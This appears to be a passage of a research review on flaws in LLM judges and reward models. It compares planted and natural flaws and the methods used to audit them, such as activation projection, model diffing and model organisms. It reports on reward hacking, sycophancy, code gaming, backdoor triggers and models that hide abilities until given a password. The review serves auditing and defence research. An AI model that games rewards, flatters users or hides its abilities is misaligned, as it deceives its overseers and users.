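Ansari and colleagues applied the same idea to individual models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They measured bias as how many places higher a judge ranked its own answer than the other judges did on average. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers were anonymous, and removing the grading criteria left the average almost unchanged at 1.26.

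The choice of measure still matters. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones. An auditor who looked only at raw scores would conclude that Terra is biased against itself.

This design cancels out differences in quality between answers, but it uses the other judges as the standard. A model with an unusual idea of good medical advice will write answers that fit that idea and then rank them highly for the same reason. The comparison shows that the judges disagree but not which of them is right, and the doctors' review that might settle this was incomplete when the study appeared.

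### Familiar style

The bias persists when answers are anonymous, which suggests that judges respond to something in the text. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge assigned roughly twice the probability to each token of an answer from its own family as to a token from another family. When they controlled for this familiarity, the family effect shrank by 61%. They treat the result as descriptive, not as proof of a cause.

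Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, instead removed style altogether. Ten language models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, so the selections they graded contained no model's wording. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied, the advantage fell to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

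A label alone again produced a bias. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described them as the judge's own than when it attributed them to another language model, regardless of their actual source. In the medical study, by contrast, showing model names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. One possible reason is that a judge does not always connect a model name with itself, while the phrase "your own" is unambiguous.

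Reward models can favour the style of a particular language model, though they write no answers themselves and so can't prefer their own. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers by 24 models and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten language models. They subtracted the typical value for the other nine from each model's value to measure how characteristic the answer was of that model. The correlation between this measure and the reward models' scores had an average strength of about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. These correlations account for about 1% of the variation in the reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for those individual models.

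Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn these styles from preference data, where answers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are common. But their test doesn't control for answer quality. If one model's style tends to come with better answers, a good reward model should score that style higher, so part of each correlation may reflect answer quality.

### How much of the preference is a flaw

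For most of these features, the size of the flaw depends on how much the reader thinks the feature is worth. Suppose a longer answer about the colour of the sky also explains why sunsets are red, and a judge scores it 1.5 points above the shorter one. A reader who thinks the addition is worth 1 point will say that the judge overrates length by 0.5. A reader who thinks it is worth nothing will put the error at 1.5, and one who thinks it is worth 2 points will say that the judge underrates length. All three would agree on the size of a planted 3-point bonus.

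More human opinions don't necessarily settle the matter, because different groups set different standards. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge labelled invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. A reward model that learned the Chatbot Arena votes perfectly would favour agreement with many mistaken moral claims. It would look accurate on further votes from the same website but sycophantic to Community Alignment's annotators.

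Researchers can avoid some of this by counting only the cases in which a judge's preference makes a wrong answer beat a right one, as Fein and colleagues do for length. This defines the flaw clearly, but it works only for questions with checkable answers. Advice, essays and most conversation don't have them, so an auditor who reports that a judge favours long or agreeable answers in those cases still has to argue that it favours them too much.

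## Whether planted flaws are sharp and natural ones diffuse

Many planted flaws are sharp, such as a fixed bonus for one phrase, while natural flaws such as length bias seem to affect almost everything a judge grades. If that difference held in general, success at finding planted flaws would be little evidence of success at finding natural ones. But "sharp" can mean three different things.

A flaw can be sharp in three ways. It can act only under a narrow condition, such as the presence of an exact phrase. It can shift the score by a fixed amount when the condition holds, rather than gradually as a feature increases. It can also lie along a few directions in the judge's activations that an auditor can isolate, whereas a flaw that is diffuse inside the judge is mixed up with the judge's representation of which answer is better.

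How broad a flaw's condition is doesn't determine how abruptly the flaw changes the score. A judge that adds 1 point to every answer with a heading has a broad condition, since headings are common, but its score jumps when a heading is present. A judge that subtracts 0.01 points per word, but only from answers in Portuguese, has a narrow condition and a penalty that grows gradually with length. An auditor couldn't tell from either description how easy the flaw would be to isolate in the activations.

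### A rare rule and a common slope

Suppose judge A gives the earlier 3-point bonus to any answer containing "in plain terms", which makes it pick the wrong answer in 0.1% of ordinary pairs. Judge B adds 0.005 points for every word, so an answer 200 words longer than the other gets one more point. This makes judge B pick the wrong answer in 6% of pairs.

An auditor tests each judge on 300 random pairs with known better answers. The chance that the sample contains at least one of judge A's phrase errors is

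1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

so about three times in four the auditor won't meet the flaw at all. A 95% chance of meeting it once would take about 3,000 pairs. With judge B, the same 300 pairs should contain about 18 length errors.

Recognising the cause is harder. Suppose each judge also gets 20% of pairs wrong for unrelated reasons, which adds 60 errors. With judge B, the longer answer won in all 18 length errors and, by chance, in about 30 of the other 60. That makes 48 out of 78, where the auditor would expect 39 if length played no part. Chance alone produces a gap this large about one time in 20, so an auditor who checks 20 features should expect roughly one false alarm. A larger sample would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't show whether the judge rewards length itself or something that comes with it, such as headings.

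Judge A's errors are hard to find, but once the auditor has one, a simple test identifies the cause. The auditor deletes one sentence at a time from the winning answer and has the judge score what is left. Deleting the sentence that contains the phrase lowers the score by about 3 points. The auditor can then add the phrase to fresh answers and check that each one gains 3 points. Judge B's errors are easy to find but harder to diagnose, because deleting a 20-word sentence lowers the score by only 0.1 points through length, which the auditor could easily mistake for a fair penalty for missing content.

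The error rates also depend on who writes the answers. A model in training that happened to write "in plain terms" and received 3 extra points could learn to put this otherwise rare phrase in every answer. Judge B's score rises slightly with each extra word, so a model can learn to write longer answers from ordinary variation in length.

### Removing a direction from the activations

To test whether a flaw is separate from the rest of a judge's grading, an auditor can remove its direction from the activations, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging, and see what else changes. The formula for this step, called null-space projection, is

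h_null = h − α (p · h) p

Here h is the list of activations just before the scoring layer, and p is the direction found by comparing contrasting examples, scaled to length 1. The product p · h measures how far the activations extend along that direction. The formula subtracts α times that component, so α = 1 removes all of it.

A hypothetical judge has two activations, one that tracks agreement with the user and one that tracks correctness, and an answer gives h = (2, 1). If the contrasting examples give the direction p = (1, 0), then p · h is 2 and the projection leaves (0, 1), which removes agreement without changing correctness. If agreement and correctness went together in the examples, the direction might instead be p = (0.6, 0.8). Then p · h is again 2, but the projection leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the correctness value falls from 1 to −0.6 even though the answer is the same.

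Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if this method can largely remove it without harming the judge's other grading, and high-complexity if it can't. They count length, hedging and position as low-complexity. In the table, the length gap is a reward model's accuracy when the correct answer is padded minus its accuracy when that answer is its normal length. The hedging penalty is the accuracy lost when the correct answer expresses doubt. Both are in percentage points.

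| Reward model | Length gap before | Length gap after | Hedging penalty before | Hedging penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 |

The projection almost eliminated the hedging penalty in every model but hardly changed the length gap in the Llama-based Skywork model. On maths questions, it reduced the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four option positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but in the smallest Skywork model only from 17.2 to 16.0. Projecting out all three biases together did little harm to other grading, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

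The results for sycophancy were different. On a set of varied reasoning questions, the larger Qwen-based Skywork model gave up a correct answer for a user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time, and the projection lowered this to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, the projection also lowered the rate at which it accepted a user's right answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, the AllenAI model gave in to wrong suggestions more often after the projection (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted right ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

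A second test helps explain why. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifiers distinguished long answers from short ones with an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00, but distinguished agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77. The activations carry information about whether an answer agrees with the user, but much less about whether the user is right.

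This is a different problem from being spread over many directions. Agreement could lie along a single direction and still be impossible to delete safely, because good and bad agreement would share that direction.

The case for calling style high-complexity is weaker. Classifiers could detect the style bias with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and after the researchers removed one direction, this fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models. After the same procedure, length bias remained at least as detectable as style bias in four of the five, with an AUC of up to 0.77. By this test, style looks about as removable as length. Fein and colleagues argue that style comes from many sources that depend on the question, so no single correction could work, but they did not test a correction for style as they did for agreement.

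### Bias directions in judges that write their scores

Results from ordinary language models used as judges suggest a simpler structure. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine test sets and altered each answer in ways that shouldn't affect its grade. Some changes added a note such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful", a label attributing the answer to the outdated model GPT-2, or a remark that the author was an extremist. Others added "citation needed" markers or made the wording longer, shorter or more emotional. Seven judges released in 2024 and 2025 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

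Unfavourable cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the note about dissatisfied reviewers lowered scores by 1.56 points, and even a note that reviewers liked the answer lowered them by 0.46. Graduate students who compared answers with and without four of the cues rated the quality as equivalent, although a judge could reasonably treat some of these notes as evidence.

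Xu and colleagues then recorded activations in three of the judges at the last token before the score, with and without the cue, and subtracted one set from the other. They kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score the expected way by at least 2 points. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, but in one layer a single direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in these differences, depending on the cue, and five directions accounted for 84% to 89%.

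Steering showed that these directions affect the score. Adding the direction for dissatisfied reviewers to the activations of unaltered answers shifted their scores by 3.43 points, compared with 0.31 for random directions of the same size. The note had shifted scores by only 1.66 points, so steering exaggerated the bias. Steering also reordered the answers, and the rank correlation between their old and new scores was only 0.58. For the three cues tested this way, subtracting a bias direction from affected answers closed 52% to 62% of the gap to the original scores, and 45% to 54% on answers held back from the fitting.

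To test whether each bias has its own direction, the researchers steered with the directions for other biases at the same strength. For the reviewer note, this produced a shift of 1.38 points, well above random and well below 3.43. The biases seem to share only part of their structure.

The directions also helped predict which altered answers a judge would mark down by a point or more. On three test sets not used in fitting, a simple predictor based on the directions had an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o-mini, which read the text and guessed whether a judge would mark it down, scored 0.62. The comparison favors the activation-based predictor, because Xu and colleagues trained it on examples and gave GPT-4o-mini none. A text classifier trained on the same examples could probably learn that notes about reviewers lower scores more than emotional wording does.

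### Whether the structure is as simple as it looks

Keeping only the pairs with a shift of 2 points or more may have made the biases look simpler than they are. Suppose a cue affects a tenth of answers strongly, always through the same internal change, and affects the rest weakly in many different ways. Analyzing only the strong cases would reveal one clean direction. The selected pairs must be unusual for some cues, such as emotional wording, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by only 0.07 points.

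The test on held-back answers doesn't remove this worry, since those answers also came from the strongly shifted group. The prediction test is better evidence that the directions matter outside the group used to find them, because it included altered answers whose scores had barely moved or not moved at all. But the finding that each bias needs only about three to five directions still comes from the strongly shifted pairs.

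The choice of cues may also have contributed. Four of the seven were short notes or labels built from templates, and adding nearly the same sentence to every answer should shift the activations in nearly the same way each time. Consistent with this, the leading direction accounted for 47% of the variation for the reviewer note, compared with 39% for emotional wording, which changes different words in each answer. The difference is modest, though, and even emotional wording needed few directions.

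These results are compatible with the failed attempt to delete sycophancy, because a bias can occupy few directions and still share them with useful information. Xu and colleagues subtracted their directions only from answers they knew the cue had harmed. They didn't measure how the same subtraction would affect all the other answers, where Fein and colleagues found the damage to helpful agreement.

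Neither team planted a flaw, so neither result shows that planted flaws occupy fewer directions than natural ones. A straightforward test would be to plant a phrase bonus in one of the five reward models, apply the same projection, and compare how much of the bonus and how much of the hedging penalty the projection removes.

### Biases that are tied to each other

Natural biases can also be mixed together, so that correcting one strengthens another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small chatbot with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for length from each score. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest level, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where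 they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

Hedging is a likely explanation. Expressing doubt adds words, which a length penalty discourages, and reward models already favour answers that sound sure, so the chatbot could score higher for both reasons by dropping its doubts. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an auditor who checked only that and answer length would have called the correction a success.

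The same researchers looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 chatbot responses to people who had described a personal conflict on a forum and been judged at fault by its users. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the chatbot and the question. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although this correlation suggested that a length penalty might increase it. A correlation between two features therefore does not guarantee that pressure on one will change the other.

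A length correction can also work on average but leave a bias among answers to the same question, which are what a reward model usually has to choose between. Huang, Qiu and colleagues published a correction in 2025 that reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to many questions. Within questions, however, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the effect of length was stronger than before. Real length bias is therefore less uniform than judge B's, which is a constant 0.005 points per word.

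*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot settle whether a correction to a reward model worked. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction, the test answers and their true quality the same, and changes only the chatbot that is about to be trained. The correction succeeds with one starting chatbot, but with others it shifts the problem to another feature or makes the answers worse. All scores on the test answers are the same in each case, so they cannot distinguish these outcomes. The paper proposes training the chatbot, or having the reward model pick the best of many answers, and then measuring several features of the result. None of the 30 published corrections it surveyed came with all the evidence this requires.

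An arbitrary planted phrase should cause less trouble of this kind. "In plain terms" has little to do with confidence or agreement, so removing the bonus for it is unlikely to change how confident or agreeable a chatbot is.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs that different flaws overlap. The researchers trained one model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its flaws, and a small neural network to detect the exploits from the reward model's activations. They studied sycophancy, length and code gaming (passing a programming test by tricks such as writing the expected output into the program). Training on code gaming alone raised sycophancy by 22.5%, though that training did not reward sycophancy. A detector trained on one of the three problems also helped suppress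 the others.

The rise in sycophancy might come from the attacking model, which could have learned a general habit of pleasing its grader. The detector provides better evidence of overlap within the reward model because it uses only that model's activations.

Results with this detector also complicate the claim that sycophancy resists correction. When Beigi and colleagues used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers, the sycophancy rate of a Llama-3.1-8B chatbot fell from 67.6% to 36.4%, close to its rate of 34.1% before reinforcement learning. Its helpfulness score barely changed (78.6, against 79.2 without the detector). A network that combines activations in complex ways may be able to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy in cases where deleting a single direction can't.

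However, the method for choosing training examples favours flaws that are easy to separate from quality. An answer counted strongly as an exploit only if it scored higher than the answer people preferred and moved the activations in an unusual direction, compared with the normal difference between a preferred and a rejected answer. A flaw that moves the activations in the same direction as a real improvement would mostly drop out of the training data. The detector's success therefore provides the least evidence about flaws most thoroughly mixed with quality.

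### Natural flaws with sharp conditions

The judges' reaction to the reviewer note in Xu and colleagues' experiment is a natural flaw with a narrow condition. Nobody is known to have trained the judges to penalise the note, and ordinary answers seldom contain one. As with judge A's phrase, an auditor who grades random answers would almost never see its effect. But a flaw with a narrow condition need not produce a single fixed jump in score, and the effect of this one may be gradual. When the researchers searched for stronger versions of the note, for example by changing the percentage of reviewers, they found one that moved scores by 2.18 points instead of 1.66.

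A case from a deployed product looks even more like a backdoor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI had used a separate reward signal to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The company compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher, which nobody had intended.

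The resulting habit had a clear condition. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as under the other settings. The reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions rose in training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The planted length preference for questions beginning with "How" also leaked into other questions, so a sharp condition can blur in a trained model whether or not anybody planted it.

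The search resembled the one for judge A's phrase. OpenAI noticed the creature words after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but connected them to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4 appeared months later. Once the investigators compared outputs with and without the words, the responsible reward signal stood out immediately.

The comparison with a backdoor has limits. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to the Nerdy personality, so the condition came from how the company organised training and may not have been part of the reward signal. An auditor testing that signal alone might have found a general preference for creature words. The preference may have covered more than two words, because the models also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often.

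### Planted flaws with diffuse conditions

Experimenters can plant diffuse flaws too, such as the earlier length preference without a trigger and the bonuses for a writing style.

The length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* is effectively a planted slope. At its highest setting, it subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens from every answer's score. The researchers chose the formula as a correction, but an experimenter could add the same formula as a flaw for auditors to find. It had no rare trigger and no jump, and it changed the chatbot's confidence as well as the length of its answers. Because the formula sat outside the reward model, an experimenter would have to train the slope into the model before using it to test white-box tools.

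A flaw's origin doesn't determine whether it is sharp. Experimenters have a practical reason to prefer sharp flaws, because an exact phrase is either present or absent, so expression rate and leakage are easy to count. With a slope, such as a score that rises with length, every answer contains the trigger to some degree, so there are no trigger-free answers to compare against. The experimenter has to measure how much each extra word adds to the score before and after planting, and decide in advance how close an auditor's estimate must be to count as a find. An auditor who reports that the judge "likes detailed answers" may have found the planted slope, a natural preference that was already there, or both.

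## Whether it matters how a flaw got into the judge

Suppose two judges give the same score to every possible answer, including a bonus of 1 for lists. An experimenter planted the bonus in the first judge, and the second picked it up by accident from human preferences. No black-box test can distinguish them, because an auditor who sends both judges the same answers gets the same scores back and so never has a reason to test them differently. An audit that finds the bonus in one judge after 400 answers will also find it in the other after 400. The harm is the same too, because a model in training would receive identical scores from either judge.

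If this is right, a flaw's origin alone makes no difference to a black-box audit. When such an audit finds planted flaws more easily than natural ones, the cause must be either a difference in the scores, such as a larger bonus, or something the auditor learned from another source. For example, an auditor who knows that a judge contains exactly one planted flaw knows when to stop searching.

The premise is very strict, though, because two real judges never agree on every answer. An auditor can test only a small sample, so flaws that look alike in the test may differ on other answers. The argument shows that a planted flaw could perfectly substitute for a natural one in a black-box audit, but not that any existing planted flaw does.

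### Backdoors and ordinary features in training data

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make a related argument about training data, using image classifiers. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a large collection of labelled photographs and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on these pictures were then more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. They also describe a trigger that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball". In both cases, the data contains a pattern linking an object to a label. They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature.

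They support this conclusion with examples. Their formal results concern what becomes possible under two assumptions, one of which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. Suppose a judge gives a phrase a bonus of 1.00 after training on 100 answers that contain it, and 1.02 after training on 101. The phrase's strength at k = 100 is 0.02. The trigger has to be stronger, by a fixed margin, than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples.

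The other assumption is that a sum of weights, one for each example the model was trained on, can predict the trained model's output. If both assumptions hold and the margin is large enough compared with the prediction error, the tampered examples are the group that reinforce one another most strongly, and a search for that group will identify them.

An exact search takes too long, so the researchers used an approximation on eight attacks against a small image collection. They removed the most suspicious tenth of the training examples (a fifth in one case) and retrained the model. In one attack, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 20% to 85%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 87% to 85%.

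The result is partly encouraging for someone auditing a judge, because a method that looks for strong features could find them whether or not someone planted them. But it may be better at finding planted ones. In one of the eight attacks, the researchers had tampered with so many images that adding another hardly changed the model. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero, and the first assumption failed until they trained on smaller samples. A judge trained on tens of thousands of comparisons in which the longer answer won may also change very little after one more, so the method could miss length bias and still find a phrase planted in a few hundred answers. The method also requires the judge's training data and a lot of computation, since the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each attack.

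### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

The argument from identical scores doesn't apply to white-box audits, because two judges can reach the same score in different ways. Let q be an answer's quality, and let l be 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 otherwise. Suppose one judge has the activations (q, l) and another has (q + l, 0), and each adds its activations to get the score q + l. If an auditor sets the second activation to zero, the first judge loses its list bonus and the second judge doesn't change.

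Training can also leave a trace that has little to do with how a flaw works. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked for such traces in 33 model organisms built from seven language models. These models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad advice about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice, and six hinted at a secret word without revealing it. The last had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

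The researchers ran each organism and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the texts. The texts were unrelated to the organism's training, so the average should reveal the training topic only if the organism's activations carry a trace of that topic whatever the text is about.

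They read the average difference in two main ways. First, they used a technique called Patchscope to insert it into the model while the model processed a prompt about repeating words, and recorded which words became likely. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of organism. Second, they steered each organism by adding the difference to its activations as it wrote. When they asked the steered cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about cat coffee.

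To test whether these clues would help an auditor, the researchers gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each organism had been trained on. Other agents received only ordinary answers from the models. Some agents could also question the organism and its original version. Another AI model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. In the table, a grade of 2 or higher counts as finding the broad objective, and a grade of 4 or higher counts as finding specific details.

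| Agent's information | Questions allowed | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the activation differences, the agent was more than twice as good at finding the broad objective and about 30 times as good at finding details. The second ratio is unstable because the baseline is close to zero. The standard for the broad objective was also fairly low, since naming the topic of the false facts was enough. Still, an agent that asked no questions did much better than one that asked 50, so the trace was very informative.

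### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't help elsewhere. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the next word slightly better by representing cakes all the time. Training never penalises it for doing this on other subjects, because the data contains none.

They tested this in three fine-tuned models by replacing the part of each one's activations that lay along the trace with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the trace had been helping with that. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting account implies. The third became slightly worse at this, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on that model, so the result is hard to interpret.

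If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers kept the number of false-fact documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary text. Even 4,000 pieces reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2.

The added text also made the models absorb the false facts less well. In the smallest Llama model, 4,000 pieces were enough to bring the trace down to the baseline, but belief in the false facts fell too. Part of the improvement may therefore come from planting a weaker behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues addressed this problem in later tests of data mixing by matching how often each habit appeared.

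Broader training left much less to find. When the researchers compared three ordinary chatbots with the same models before chat training, they found no clear trace, apart from a few ambiguous Chinese words in one model. They didn't have the companies' training data, so they used a public chat dataset to decide what counted as relevant and could have missed a trace. Three models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images fell in between, with weak traces that sometimes helped the agent.

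### How unusual narrow fine-tuning is

In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) argue more generally that narrow fine-tuning is a poor model of how companies train AI, for three main reasons. Narrow data leave most of a model's behaviour unspecified, so odd behaviour can appear outside the training topic without penalty. The model can also come to represent the training topic even where it is irrelevant. Finally, they suspect that behaviour learned this way disappears more easily when the context changes.

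Salience is the most direct problem for audits. Slocum had planted false facts in models to create test cases for auditors, but the facts came up in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the auditors' task too easy. An informal analysis with the logit lens showed the facts in the models' activations before anyone had asked about them. After Slocum and Cloud mixed generic text into the training data, new models still treated the facts as true, but the facts seemed less salient.

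Cloud and Slocum list six well-known studies whose conclusions might not generalise for reasons like these. One is the auditing exercise mentioned earlier, in which a chatbot learned about reward-model biases from synthetic documents. They say the planted knowledge may have been unusually salient, but they don't claim that anyone has shown the result to be wrong.

They also give three reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. Researchers who understand why it produces an effect can sometimes predict the same effect under other kinds of training. Some customers do fine-tune models on narrow data. Future models with harmful goals might also represent those goals very saliently.

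One reader replied to the post that every training method after pretraining is narrow, and that leading companies' models show the same problems. Another answered that narrowness is a matter of degree, and that researchers' training data are narrower still. Fragility was acknowledged as a problem by a researcher who had worked on one of the six studies, which concerned models that hide an ability until they receive a password. On a toy task, that team had found fine-tuned behaviour more fragile than behaviour trained from scratch. The researcher's best guess was that the study had underestimated, by a factor of 2 to 10, how many training examples it takes to recover the hidden ability. A later post, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, also reports unrealistic behaviour in existing model organisms, including those from *AuditBench*.

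The answer about degree seems right, and it suggests that whether the training examples share a common feature is a more useful distinction than whether the flaw was planted or natural. On the overfitting account, a shared feature should leave a trace no matter who chose the examples. A company that fine-tuned a judge only on legal documents might leave a strong trace by accident, while an experimenter who mixed a planted flaw into varied data might leave almost none.

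### Flaws inherited from pretraining

Some natural flaws are in the model before anyone trains it as a judge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier experiment found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest to versions of "Freedom".

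To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "family" and "friends". Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

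The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma language models gave to these words, both after pretraining alone and after later training to follow instructions. To compare the language models directly, the researchers treated the difference between them as if it were a reward model:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log(P₂(y | x) / P₁(y | x))

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y to question x, β sets the scale, and c(x) is the same for every answer to that question. The score is high when P₂ is much larger than P₁. Very rare words can produce huge ratios, so the comparison gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" on the Llama side in all 21 pairings of three sizes of Gemma with seven versions of Llama.

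To check this weighted score, they had first trained a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority. The score recovered those words better than the alternatives did. This is a modest example of using a planted preference to choose a tool and then applying it to natural ones.

Finally, they trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then stayed roughly constant. Using more data reduced the gap, which became small with about 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both families with that much data. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team used a training method designed to preserve some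 of the original language model.

These preferences are less clearly flaws in the sense used here. "Love" isn't a wrong answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a preference among single words may have little effect on grades for full answers. But if identical preference data produce different rankings, the data alone can't justify both. Something from pretraining is affecting scores that are supposed to represent the preferences in the data.

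### The missing clean reference model

An auditor looking for a planted flaw can use model diffing to compare the judge with a copy from before the planting, which doesn't have the flaw. If the judge inherited a bias from the language model it was built from, that model is the obvious reference, but it has the bias too. Subtracting its activations from the judge's removes most of what the two models share, including the bias the auditor wants to find.

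Going back further doesn't help. Before pretraining, the model is a network of random numbers that can't process language, so comparing it with the judge would show everything the judge learned in training. A model from another family has different biases, but it also differs in almost every other way, and its activations don't correspond one to one with the judge's. Christian and colleagues avoided the mismatch in activations by comparing outputs for words in both families' vocabularies. Their comparison shows where Llama's and Gemma's outputs differ, but it can't show which model is biased, and it misses any bias they share.

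An auditor has a better chance of finding flaws that come from preference data, because the language model from before preference training may not have them. But comparing that model with the judge would also show everything the judge learned about grading. A preference for long answers would be one change among many, and the auditor would still have to separate it from the useful ones.

Strong planted traces can be found without such a close reference. Minder and colleagues repeated their test on false-fact organisms from two model families, comparing them with versions from before chat training. The difference included all the effects of chat training as well as the planted facts, yet the agent did about as well as before. Lacking an exact earlier copy is therefore less of an obstacle to finding a narrowly planted flaw than to finding a natural one.

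Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose building a substitute reference model. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

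One experiment tested a chatbot that quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed, to see whether groups related to the trigger came near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78, while random orderings averaged 0.18.

The method depends on ordinary prompts not triggering the hidden behaviour, so it is poorly suited to many natural flaws. If someone adapted it to a judge that favours long answers, the ordinary answers would vary in length, and the substitute would learn the judge's preference for length along with everything else. The two models would then differ little in how they respond to length, which is where the auditor needs a large difference. The method would be better suited to a natural flaw that appears only under a rare condition.

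### Whether judges carry the same traces

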